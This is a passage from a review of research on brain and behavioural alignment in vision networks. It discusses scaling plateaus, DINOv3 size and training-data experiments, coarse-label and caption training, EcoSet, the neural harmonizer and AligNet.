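The neural plateau could have been specific to the recordings, which came from a few macaques looking at textures and rendered objects. In 2026, Gokce and colleagues tested the same networks on eight datasets, including monkey recordings, human fMRI, two sets of EEG recordings and one set of MEG recordings. EEG measures voltages on the scalp, and MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Both can follow responses from one hundredth of a second to the next, but they locate the activity much less precisely than fMRI does.

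Alignment rose and then levelled off in all eight datasets as compute, the number of training images or the number of parameters increased. The plateau therefore appears across species, recording methods and sets of pictures.

The plateau was higher for the monkey recordings with THINGS photographs and for the Natural Scenes fMRI data, and lower for EEG and MEG. Some of this variation probably comes from the recordings. The scores are divided by the noise ceiling, which corrects for noise in the responses a network has to predict, but not for a poor mapping fitted to scarce or noisy responses. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the mapping on more brain data improved scores more than extra pretraining did. A plateau at 0.5 therefore does not mean that the network has captured exactly half of what there is to capture.

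The 2026 study reuses the networks from 2025, so it is not an independent replication. The best evidence that the plateau continues at larger scales is that the 12 public networks outside the fit still followed its curves. The largest of these used about 5,000 times as much compute as the largest network in the controlled set, by the study's measure, which counts a single pass through the training images.

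The researchers also repeated the analysis with RSA and a related measure called centred kernel alignment, neither of which needs a fitted mapping. The trends were in the same direction but weaker. When they applied a linear mapping before calculating these measures, the results closely matched the main ones. However, they kept the layers they had chosen by linear predictivity, so this was only a partial check on the choice of measure.

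### Larger networks or more data

Adding training data improved alignment more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that enlarging networks while training them on a full dataset would bring alignment to at most 0.44. Enlarging the dataset would bring it to at most 0.46 with ImageNet and 0.48 with EcoSet. The differences between these limits are too small to be very convincing alone, but other results support the same conclusion. Within a family, larger networks needed many more images than smaller ones to reach the same alignment. In the 2026 study, alignment also levelled off earlier when parameters were increased than when data was.

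To find the best balance, Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a formula with both quantities:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the misalignment, or 1 minus the alignment score. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images the network processes in training, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the misalignment that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows, so it makes sense to use extra compute to increase whichever of the two lowers L more.

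In the best allocation, the number of parameters (N) grew as C^0.3 and the number of images (D) as C^0.7, where C is compute. Gokce and Schrimpf describe this as a 30/70 split of compute between model and data, but 0.3 and 0.7 are exponents, not shares. With ten times as much compute, the best allocation has about twice as many parameters and five times as many images. With a thousand times as much, it has about 8 times as many parameters and 126 times as many images.

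The experiment does not separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more training. Most of the networks went through their training set 100 times, in batches of 512 images, and adjusted their parameters once per batch. Training on one image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories therefore involved about 200 adjustments, while training on the full dataset involved about 250,000.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that more varied training images did little to improve models' agreement with human ratings of distorted pictures when the number of presentations stayed the same. Neural alignment may behave differently, but the 30/70 result alone does not show that adding a new photograph improves it more than repeating an old one.

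### Gains in higher areas

The benefit of scaling for alignment increased along the visual system, from V1 through V2, V4 and IT, and was largest for behaviour. Part of the reason seems to be that, before any training, ResNets and EfficientNets already predicted neural responses to some extent, but no network had much behavioural alignment. The random filters in an untrained convolutional network still respond to local contrasts in the image, which may be enough to predict some of the activity in early visual areas.

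The V1 and V2 scores come from textures and the V4 and IT scores from objects, so the difference between areas could partly come from the different images. The newer THINGS recordings avoid this problem because they cover V1, V4 and IT in the same two monkeys with the same photographs. Among the networks trained on ImageNet, Gokce and colleagues found that alignment correlated with classification accuracy at 0.62 in V1, 0.78 in V4 and 0.82 in IT. These correlations measure how closely alignment follows accuracy, not how much alignment improves, but the order of the areas is the same.

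### Architectures that start apart and end together

When networks had few training images, architecture made a large difference. CORnet-S did best, and ConvNeXts and vision transformers did worst. The gaps narrowed with more data, and at the largest scales vision transformers could overtake CORnet-S. This may be why Conwell and colleagues, who surveyed trained public networks, found so little difference between architectures.

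A likely explanation is that convolution builds in the assumption, well suited to natural images, that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. A transformer has to learn more of this from examples. But the experiment did not completely isolate architecture, because Gokce and Schrimpf trained the ConvNeXts and transformers with their designers' recommended settings and the other networks with a common set. Some of the early lag could come from training methods that work poorly on very small datasets.

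Two changes to the training method did not remove the plateau either. ResNets trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR showed the same pattern as those trained on labels: neural alignment levelled off while behavioural alignment kept rising. Ten further passes of adversarial training improved alignment, but the improved scores lay along the curve fitted to ordinary networks, so adversarial training seems to have had much the same effect as additional compute. In the 2026 study, training networks partly on brain recordings did raise their scores slightly beyond what pretraining achieved.

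### DINOv3 at four sizes

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) studied much larger networks, all versions of Meta's self-supervised vision transformer DINOv3. They trained versions with 21 million, 86 million, 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters on the same 1.7 billion images with the same settings. They also followed a version with 7 billion parameters through its training.

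They used ridge regression to predict the fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset and averaged the correlations over voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan.

| Parameters | Mean fMRI score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The scores look low because the average includes many voxels that a network can hardly predict, some of them far from the visual areas. The best single voxel reached 0.45 with the 7-billion-parameter network. Unlike Gokce and colleagues, the researchers did not divide by a noise ceiling, so the two groups' scores are not comparable.

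Each larger network scored higher than the one before, and Raugel and colleagues report that the differences are significant at p < 0.001. But the largest network, with 52 times as many parameters as the smallest, scored only 0.011 higher, a gain of about 11%. Dividing all four scores by a common noise ceiling would raise them but leave that percentage unchanged. A low p-value means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with enough voxels or images even a tiny difference can reach p < 0.001.

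Training raised the mean score of the 7-billion-parameter network from 0.03 to 0.09, a gain more than five times as large as the difference between the smallest and largest networks in the table.

The gains from size also shrink. Each step in the table multiplies the number of parameters by roughly four, and the successive gains are 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. Four networks are too few to fit a reliable curve, but the shrinking gains are consistent with an approaching plateau and give no reason to expect a large improvement from another fiftyfold increase in parameters.

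The effect of size is harder to judge because the 7-billion-parameter network's final score of 0.09 is lower than the smallest network's 0.096. Raugel and colleagues do not explain this, and the two analyses may have used different voxels or layers, so the scores do not establish that alignment falls above 1.1 billion parameters. But the steady increase with size has been shown only up to that point.

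The length of training is also unclear. The description of the method gives 5 million training steps for the four networks, but the caption of the size comparison gives 400,000 for the final scores. Larger networks also became brainlike faster, so if the lower figure is correct, the smaller ones might close some of the gap with more training.

### Where the gains from size appear

Size mattered most in higher areas, including Brodmann area 45 in the prefrontal cortex, and had much less effect in V1 and V2. This agrees with what Gokce and Schrimpf found along the ventral stream, and extends it beyond the visual system. The difference between areas may also help to explain why the two groups describe their results so differently. In the same fMRI dataset, Gokce and colleagues analysed only areas that respond reliably to images, whereas Raugel and colleagues included prefrontal areas. Alignment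 could be close to its limit in visual cortex and still be improving elsewhere.

DINOv3 became brainlike in a similar order. Raugel and colleagues calculated a "half time" for each brain region, the point in training at which the network reached half its final score for that region. Regions farther from V1 had later half times, and the correlation between half time and distance was 0.91. Over all voxels, the half time came after only about 2% of training, or some 800 million image presentations.

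The half time makes early learning look faster than it was, because the network did not start from zero. Half of the final score of 0.09 is 0.045, which is only a quarter of the way up from the untrained score of 0.03. An area that the untrained network already predicts fairly well will also have an early half time, even if the network improves no faster there than in other areas, so the order of the areas partly depends on their starting scores.

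Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with human development. Regions with later half times tend to expand more in surface area between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and to have less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals (−0.85). These correlations are based on a small set of regions, and many properties of the cortex change together from sensory to prefrontal areas, so the correlations do not show that children's brains and DINOv3 learn in the same way.

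### Photographs, satellite images and cells

DINOv3 needs no labels, so researchers can train it on images that have no everyday categories. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter version on 10 million images each. They used ordinary "human-centric" pictures for one copy, satellite images for another, and fluorescence microscope images of cells for the third. The human-centric pictures came from a collection that included web images, street views and ImageNet. An earlier version of the paper, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), adds that the web images came from public Instagram posts, which means many of them show what people chose to photograph.

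All three copies had the same architecture, number of images and training length, so comparing them isolates the effect of image type much better than comparing public networks does. All three became more brainlike with training. By the end, the copy trained on human-centric pictures had significantly higher fMRI scores than the other two (p < 0.001), in V1 as well as in prefrontal cortex. It also did better on two measures of whether the network's layers follow the order of processing in the brain. One compares the depth of the layer that best fits a brain region with that region's distance from V1, and the other compares the depth of the best-fitting layer with the timing of MEG responses.

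The improvement from satellite and cell images suggests that very different kinds of images share some of what a network needs. Edges and textures are obvious candidates, since they appear in both aerial and street-level photographs of a city. Raugel and colleagues found this partial match with the brain mainly in early visual areas.

Gokce and Schrimpf found a similar effect with less exotic images. They trained ResNet-18 on several other datasets and compared the results with the curves for ImageNet and EcoSet. A network trained on ImageNet-21K, with about 11 million images in 10,450 categories, scored about as well as those curves predicted. Networks trained on Places365 fell below the curves. That dataset has about 1.8 million images, more than standard ImageNet, but they show scenes such as landscapes and rooms. Training on 1.2 million images of handwritten digits hardly improved alignment.

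A large dataset therefore does little for neural alignment if its images cover too narrow a range. The digits are an extreme case, because they are simple grey shapes with almost none of the variety of a natural scene. The Places365 result is more informative, and it fits the low scores that Conwell and colleagues found for networks trained only on images of places.

It is less clear which property of ordinary photographs makes the difference. They contain familiar objects, but they also have characteristic colours, textures and viewpoints. Raugel and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and they note that higher brain-similarity scores might partly come from a closer match between the training images and the pictures in the experiment. The people in the scanner saw everyday scenes, a kind of picture that was new to the network trained on satellite images but not to the one trained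 on human-centric images. Scanning people while they look at satellite or microscope images would help show how much of the advantage comes from this match.

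## Controlled training experiments: objectives and labels

Networks trained on the same photographs can learn different things if their training objectives differ. One network might learn to sort the photographs into 1,000 categories, another to sort them into eight, and a third to match them to captions. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that odd-one-out accuracy varied by seven points among ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives. Later experiments changed the labels while keeping the architecture and photographs fixed. Labels had a large effect on agreement with human similarity judgments and a smaller, less certain effect on neural alignment.

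### Sorting ImageNet into eight classes

Some of ImageNet's categories are very narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. Children learn broad distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, well before they learn such narrow ones. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) tested whether training on broad distinctions alone could make a network humanlike.

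Mehta and Bonner derived their broad classes from a "source" network that another team had already trained, such as CLIP. They collected the network's representations of about 1.26 million ImageNet photographs and scaled each representation to the same length. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each photograph has a position along each of these directions, which are called components. Splitting the photographs at the median of the first component gives two classes, adding a split at the median of the second gives four, and n splits give 2ⁿ. They made sets of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes this way.

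The eight-class set needs three splits. A photograph gets a 1 for each component on which it lies above the median and a 0 for each on which it does not. If these digits are b₁, b₂ and b₃, its class number is

4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not on the second has the digits 1, 0, 1 and belongs to class 5. When the components come from CLIP, the first separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other. So a lion and an orange on a tree would probably fall on the same side of the first split and on opposite sides of the second.

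Each label carries at most three bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers, while a choice among 1,000 categories carries almost ten. The eight classes differ in size because the medians are calculated over the whole collection rather than within the classes that earlier splits created. With CLIP as the source, the classes range from 94,073 to 221,129 photographs.

The source network supplied only the labels. Mehta and Bonner trained new networks on those labels from random starting weights, using a design similar to AlexNet, and trained the same design on ImageNet's original 1,000 categories as a baseline. In this main experiment, they trained every network on the same million or so photographs with the same settings, and only the size of the final layer varied with the number of classes. They repeated each condition with three random seeds.

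### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, recordings from macaque IT, and human similarity judgments of THINGS objects. The judgments came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, which an earlier team had condensed into 66 numbers for each kind of object. Mehta and Bonner used RSA for all three comparisons, choosing each network's best layer on one set of images or objects and scoring that layer on another.

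Training on eight classes was enough to match or exceed the 1,000-class baseline in the higher visual areas of both species. In early visual areas, training of any kind made little difference, and an untrained network matched macaque V1 best.

The improvement on similarity judgments was much larger. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people more than the 1,000-class baseline did, and the difference was statistically significant. It also agreed with people more than every pretrained network in the comparison, including DINOv3 and CLIP. Mehta and Bonner did not test whether those differences were significant, and the comparison is less well controlled because the pretrained networks also differ in architecture and training data.

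A network trained on CLIP's labels can end up more humanlike than CLIP, probably because the broad classes are present in the source network's representation but do not dominate it. When Mehta and Bonner plotted AlexNet's representations, four classes derived from AlexNet overlapped, but they were well separated in a new network trained on those four classes. Discarding detail from a 1,000-class network did not have the same effect. When each representation was reduced to its leading components, the coarsely trained network still matched people and visual cortex better once three or more components were kept.

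This fits the results from the Levels dataset, where standard networks often failed on triplets that mixed very different kinds of object. A network trained on eight broad classes may learn some of the relations between categories that 1,000 separate labels leave out.

Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on only ten photographs from each ImageNet category, about 1% of the usual number. With coarse labels, these networks matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class baseline trained on all the photographs. However, the labels depended on much more data, because the splits came from the full ImageNet collection and CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images. The result shows only that a new network needs few photographs once good labels exist.

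The effect also appeared in three modern architectures, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. In each, the network trained on coarse labels matched or beat the 1,000-class version on both human fMRI and similarity judgments. However, each condition had only one network, and the transformers had completed only 20 of 90 planned passes through the data. Incomplete training probably does not explain the transformer's result on similarity judgments, because a fully trained public version also scored below the small eight-class network.

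### Which broad classes work

Training on a small number of classes is not enough by itself to make a network match higher visual cortex. As a control, Mehta and Bonner shrank every photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and applied the same procedure to the raw pixel values, which grouped the images by simple properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes matched higher visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

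Classes that people designed worked much better. Mehta and Bonner made eight classes from three distinctions known to matter in visual cortex: natural or manufactured, small enough to hold in the hand or larger, and indoor or outdoor. A language model sorted the 1,000 ImageNet categories into these classes, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. The network trained on these classes matched the 1,000-class baseline on human visual cortex and beat it on similarity judgments. On both measures, it scored slightly below the network trained on CLIP-derived classes.

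A third set of labels came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. With these labels, alignment rose as the number of classes increased. The networks beat the 1,000-class baseline on similarity judgments when trained on 10 or more classes, but beat it on visual cortex only at 57 classes. Eight classes is therefore not a special number, and alignment depends on which distinctions the labels make as well as how many.

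Classification accuracy did not explain these differences. Networks trained on labels from different sources varied widely in accuracy on their own tasks but reached similar alignment.

### Human knowledge in the labels

CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so its components may already reflect human ideas about which things belong together. If so, the new networks could be picking up human knowledge through their labels. Mehta and Bonner stress that each label carries little information, but they accept that this limit doesn't apply to the knowledge that shaped the classes. They also point to their handcrafted classes, which did not depend on a pretrained network, but this only partly answers the concern because those classes came from human concepts too.

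The labels derived from DINOv3 better test whether human knowledge in the labels explains the advantage, since DINOv3 learned from images without labels or captions. Networks trained with eight or more of these classes still agreed with human similarity judgments significantly more than the 1,000-class baseline did. The baseline's labels came from people and carried more information per image, so human knowledge in the labels cannot explain the advantage by itself, although some kinds may help more than others.

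### Whether the test favours broad categories

A second objection is that a network could score well on RSA by separating broad categories such as animals, food and vehicles, even if it arranged the animals among themselves quite unlike a person would. RSA compares every pair of objects, and most pairs come from different broad categories. If the 1,484 objects in the final test fell evenly into ten groups, about 90% of the pairs would contain objects from different groups. According to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), people's choices in this task also mainly reflect broad categories, because the triplets consist of randomly selected images.

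For visual cortex, Mehta and Bonner checked their result with ridge regression, which reweights a network's features. Networks trained on eight coarse classes came close to the 1,000-class baseline, and those trained on 32 matched it. Coarse labels therefore still seem to be enough for good neural alignment, but the regression gives little support to the idea that they are better than fine-grained ones. The 1,000-class network apparently holds much of the same information, weighted differently.

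For similarity judgments, they scored each object separately. The eight-class network did better than the baseline on 82% of objects and had a higher average in all ten broad groups, so its advantage is not confined to a few categories. But each object's score covers its similarity to every other object, most of which belong to other groups, so the analysis does not test how well the network orders similar things. The fine triplets in Levels, each drawn from a single category, would test this more directly.

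Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people recognise far more than eight categories and that this requires further learning. They suggest that a network might learn broad classes first and finer ones later.

### Captions or a larger dataset

Captions, by contrast, can describe a picture in much more detail than a category label. Interest in them grew because CLIP, which was trained on captions, predicted responses in human visual cortex better than earlier networks. But CLIP had also trained on several hundred times as many images as a typical ImageNet network, so its advantage could come from the captions or, as *The perceptual primacy of feeling* acknowledges, from the number or diversity of the images.

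Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of CLIP's dataset from that of its captions. According to *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they compared a CLIP-style network with a self-supervised one trained on the same collection, YFCC15M. With the same training data, the CLIP-style network's advantage in matching human visual cortex shrank. The remaining advantage was mostly in areas that respond to bodies and faces, perhaps because captions often describe what people are doing. On this evidence, the dataset explains part of CLIP's lead, and captions may explain some of the rest.

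In *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023) compared networks from the SLIP family, which includes versions trained on YFCC15M with captions, with images alone, or with both. With architecture and data held constant, they found no evidence that captions improved predictions of responses in human visual cortex, but strong evidence that captions improved predictions of how people felt about the images. Demircan and colleagues later saw a similar benefit in tasks where people learn from pictures, so captions seem to help more reliably with behaviour than with brain responses.

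Recordings of individual neurons don't support either explanation. For each of two architectures, *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* compared versions trained on different datasets. In both comparisons, the version trained on ImageNet predicted neural responses significantly better than those trained on other data, which included CLIP's image-text pairs and 3.5 billion Instagram images.

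### A richer target for the same images

One experiment does favour captions for predicting brain activity, but it uses them differently. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, gave captions to MPNet, a language model that converts a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained vision networks to produce that list from the image alone. Control networks learned to list the object categories in the image instead. The two groups had the same architecture, random seeds and 48,000 training images, so only their objective differed.

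Using RSA, Doerig and colleagues found that the caption-trained networks matched a wide range of higher visual areas significantly better than the controls did. This also held for ResNet-50. Object categories could be read from the caption-trained networks about as well as from the controls, but the controls held less of the information in the captions. This suggests that a caption target preserves category information and adds information about the scene, such as how its objects relate to one another.

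The caption-trained networks also outperformed nearly all of 13 existing models in each region tested, including CLIP and others trained on hundreds of millions of images. Doerig and colleagues removed every picture used in the brain experiment before training, but the remaining images came from the same photograph collection. To check whether this gave their networks an advantage, they compared category-trained networks that had learned from this collection with others trained on EcoSet. The networks trained on the collection did no better, so the choice of images probably does not explain the result.

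The small number of images is still somewhat misleading, because MPNet had learned from a large amount of text. The participants' task is also a concern, because they had to remember which pictures they had already seen and may have silently described the scenes to help themselves.

The different baselines may help explain why this result looks more favourable to captions than the SLIP comparison does. Doerig and colleagues compared captions with a list of object categories, whereas the SLIP comparison included self-supervised training on images alone. Captions could be a better training target than a list of categories without being better than a good self-supervised objective.

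Very coarse labels and detailed captions can both improve on standard labels. Broad classes and caption representations both give the network some information about which images belong near one another, and this may matter more than how much detail the target contains.

### Language and the damaged brain

Better predictions from a caption-trained network do not show that language shapes human vision, because captions also describe relations that exist without language, such as a hand using a hammer. Macaques have no language, yet Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models trained only on text predict macaque IT about as well as vision models do.

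Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a link to language in human brain activity. They compared CLIP with a label-trained ResNet-50 and the self-supervised network MoCo. All three had the same architecture, but their training data were not matched. In four fMRI datasets, CLIP accounted for activity in visual cortex that the other two did not, and this effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas lie.

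They then studied 33 stroke patients. In patients with more damage to the connection between visual cortex and a language area in the left hemisphere, CLIP matched the visual responses less well and MoCo matched them better. CLIP's larger training set cannot easily explain that pattern. However, the group is small and the evidence is a correlation across patients, whose strokes may also have caused other damage.

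### EcoSet

EcoSet changes the images and the labels together. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (*An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning*, 2021) chose its categories from concrete nouns common in spoken English, estimating frequency from film and television subtitles. Unlike ImageNet, EcoSet has categories for man, woman and child. Most of its categories are at the level people normally use, such as "dog" instead of a particular breed.

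Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies each of AlexNet and vNet on EcoSet, and another ten of each on ImageNet. vNet is a ten-layer network whose units cover areas of the image similar in size to those in human visual cortex. They then used RSA to compare the networks with two fMRI datasets. Training on EcoSet rather than ImageNet improved the match to higher visual cortex for both architectures and in both datasets. In the final layers, the EcoSet networks captured up to 17 percentage points more of the explainable variance.

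The improvement remained when Mehrer and colleagues retrained vNet on reduced versions of the datasets with matched numbers of categories and images. It was larger for people and animals than for inanimate objects, even though ImageNet has a higher proportion of animate categories, so more examples of animals cannot explain it. They suggest that the cause may be EcoSet's choice of categories and its use of ordinary categories instead of narrow ones. The second suggestion agrees with Mehta and Bonner's results, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs.

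Both EcoSet networks matched higher visual cortex significantly better than the ImageNet-trained VGG-19 and DenseNet-169, even though VGG-19 has about five times as many parameters as vNet and DenseNet-169 was the top network on Brain-Score in 2018.

The evidence on similarity judgments conflicts. Mehrer and colleagues found that training on EcoSet improved how well their networks matched the way people arranged 92 pictured objects by similarity, by about six or seven percentage points of explainable variance in the final layer. Muttenthaler and colleagues later found that three EcoSet networks agreed with human judgments less than ImageNet networks did. A linear probe also improved the EcoSet networks' agreement less than it improved that of ImageNet networks with identical architectures.

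The choice of test objects may explain some of this disagreement. EcoSet's advantage in visual cortex was greatest for people and animals, but Mehta and Bonner count only 205 living things among the 1,854 kinds of object in THINGS. If EcoSet's advantage for similarity judgments is also greatest for people and animals, it would have little effect on an average over THINGS. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test this explanation, and EcoSet's benefit for similarity judgments remains uncertain.

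### Learning from objects in motion

EcoSet still consists of separate, labelled photographs, whereas people see objects move and turn. In *Ecological Data and Objectives Align Deep Neural Network Representations with Humans*, Nagaraj, Ashok and colleagues (2023) trained networks on large datasets that show objects across space and time, with an objective meant to capture the causal structure of those changes. Their representations changed smoothly as an object rotated in three dimensions. They also predicted people's decisions and reaction times on images common in perception experiments.

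Reaction times add useful information to labels, because people can label two pictures equally well but take longer to recognise one of them. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that their approach can easily be scaled up. But it changes both the data and the objective, so its success does not show which change made the networks more humanlike.

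## Training models directly on human judgments or brain data

Changing the labels can make a network more humanlike while its size and training photographs stay the same. A more direct approach is to train the network on human data. Researchers have tried this with maps of the image regions people rely on, similarity judgments, and brain recordings. Alignment rose each time, but by very different amounts. If human data raises alignment where extra scale does not, a lack of capacity is probably not what holds networks back. The results support that conclusion better than they support the idea that networks lack information about people.

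### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues built the neural harmonizer to reverse the decline they had found in how well networks' importance maps match people's. It gives ImageNet training a second goal: besides labelling each picture correctly, the network should produce an importance map like the one from ClickMe players. Training minimises

L = CE + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(m))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + λ₂ Σ θ²

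CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error. The network's gradient map is m and the human map is h. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several resolutions, so a network does better if it relies on roughly the right area than on the wrong one. z rescales each map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ⁺ replaces negative values with 0, so only regions of above-average importance count. The last term discourages large parameters (θ), and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

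Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. People give them importance values of 8, 4, 2 and 2, which become 1.63, 0, 0 and 0 after rescaling and setting negatives to zero. A network with values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 relies mostly on the sky, and its values become 0, 0, 0 and 1.63. The mismatch between the two sets is about 2.3. A network with values of 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02 would have no mismatch, even though its original values are a hundred times smaller than people's.

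Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. For images without a human map, they used classification error alone. The vision transformer's alignment score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, compared with 38% for the best network with ordinary training, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by about 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNet-B0's alignment rose substantially, with hardly any gain in accuracy.

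The training settings could explain part of the gain in accuracy. This is unlikely for ResNet-50 and VGG16, because ordinary training with the same settings reproduced their published accuracy, but Fel and colleagues do not describe the same check for the transformer.

Because harmonized networks are trained to have humanlike gradients, tests that were not part of the training are more informative. The networks also matched the separate Clicktionary maps better. On the timed task with partly hidden animals, they broke the trend for more accurate networks to resemble people less, and the transformer did especially well. The harmonizer therefore seems to have changed how the networks recognise objects, not just their gradient maps.

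### Better predictions of monkey neurons

In 2023, Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks (VGG16, ResNetV2-50, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers LeViT and MaxViT) and tested them on the recordings from face-selective areas of monkey IT. At all three recording sites, the harmonized networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than the best of the 135 unharmonized networks (p < 0.01 at one site and p < 0.001 at the other two).

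Linsley and colleagues also compared a harmonized ResNet-50 with a standard one, using a technique that breaks a network's predictions down into the visual features behind them. In the harmonized network, parts of faces, arms and heads accounted for most of the predicted activity. The standard network's predictions depended on backgrounds, edges at particular angles, and a feature that mixed several body parts.

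This is some of the best evidence that human data can make a network more humanlike in general, because the training data, people's clicks on ImageNet photographs, had so little in common with the test data, the responses of neurons in another species. But the recordings have weaknesses, including only 14 photographs per monkey, and even the harmonized networks explained only 50% to 60% of the variance in the neurons' responses. Linsley and colleagues call the method a short-term solution and expect that networks would do better still if they learned about the visual world more as primates do.

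It is also unclear how much the improvement depends on anything specific to people. Human maps mostly direct a network away from the background and towards the object. A plain outline of each object might produce much of the same improvement without indicating which parts people find useful. The comparison was only with networks that had no such guidance, so it cannot show how much the information about useful parts contributed.

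### How AligNet generates its labels

Similarity judgments are harder to use for training because they cover so few images. The THINGS data include millions of odd-one-out choices, but only 1,854 images. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 alongside the Levels data, addresses this by using one network to imitate human judgments on a much larger set of images.

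This "teacher" is SigLIP-So400m, an image-text network that represents each picture as a list of 1,152 numbers, x. Muttenthaler and colleagues leave the network itself unchanged and fit a transformation of its output:

x′ = Wx + b

This closely resembles the linear probe from the 2022 survey, except that the teacher learns from probabilities instead of single choices. The statistical model VICE estimates how likely people are to pick each pair in a triplet as the most similar, so the teacher also learns which triplets people find ambiguous. A penalty keeps W close to a uniform rescaling, to preserve the finer distinctions SigLIP had already learned. The transformation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

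Muttenthaler and colleagues then run about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and sort them into 500 clusters of similar images. They draw ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. They label each triplet with probabilities computed from the teacher's three pairwise similarities, so no person judges these triplets.

Finally, they fine-tune other networks, the "students", to reproduce the labels. For each triplet, the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

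Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q is the student's. If the teacher gives the three pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the mismatch is about 0.19. If the student moves to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, it falls to about 0.02. A further penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their starting values, so that it does not forget what it had learned before.

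### Scores before and after AligNet

The main experiments used seven student models: three supervised ImageNet classifiers of different sizes, two self-supervised models (DINO and DINOv2), a smaller SigLIP, and CapPa, which was trained to write captions. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among them. The "unaligned teacher" column shows a control in which the students learned from SigLIP-So400m without the transformation fitted to human judgments. The first four rows give odd-one-out accuracy, and the rest give rank correlations with human similarity judgments.

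| Test | Before | Unaligned teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 34.8–51.2% | 46.4–50.0% | 59.4–62.5% |
| Levels, coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 49.4–58.8% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Levels, fine | 40.8–62.9% | 55.3–59.8% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Levels, class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 88.5–93.2% | 93.1–94.2% |
| Arrangements of 118 photographs | 0.04–0.49 | 0.37–0.54 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Arrangements of 144 photographs | 0.05–0.46 | 0.36–0.49 | 0.66–0.67 |
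| Ratings across categories | 0.09–0.48 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Ratings within a category | 0.22–0.47 | 0.42–0.49 | 0.45–0.52 |

Performance improved most on the coarse triplets, where standard networks had done worst. Every student scored above the human ceiling of 61.9% on them. That ceiling is how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others, so a network can exceed it by agreeing with the majority more often than a typical participant does.

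The students also became much more alike, with the gap between the best and worst on THINGS shrinking from 16 points to 3. In the longer preprint, Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the remaining differences were not statistically significant, and conclude that aligned networks match people equally well whatever their architecture, training data or objective. The experiment supports this for training data and objective but hardly tests architecture, because all seven students are vision transformers.

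### Capacity and what the networks already knew

The three supervised classifiers show most clearly that limited capacity did not cause the poor alignment. Before AligNet, the largest, with 305 million parameters, scored 34.8% on THINGS, barely above chance and below the 39.3% of the smallest, with 22 million. Training on human-aligned labels raised the smallest network's score by 20 points, to 59.4%. The largest, with fourteen times as many parameters, then scored only 1.4 points higher, at 60.8%. The smallest network also reached 67.1% on the coarse triplets, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

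Larger networks gained more from the better labels. With a simple classifier trained on ten labelled examples per category, AligNet improved average accuracy by 2.4 points for the small network, 6.3 for the medium one and 8.3 for the large one. Size seems to help a network absorb this kind of information, but not to provide it on its own.

The evidence that models lack information about people is less straightforward, because some of the improvement came from what the teacher had learned before it was aligned. The medium-sized classifier rose from 34.9% to 47.5% on THINGS with the unaligned teacher and to 60.5% with the aligned one, so about half of its gain did not depend on the human judgments. DINOv2, however, got slightly worse with the unaligned teacher, so its whole improvement came from the human data.

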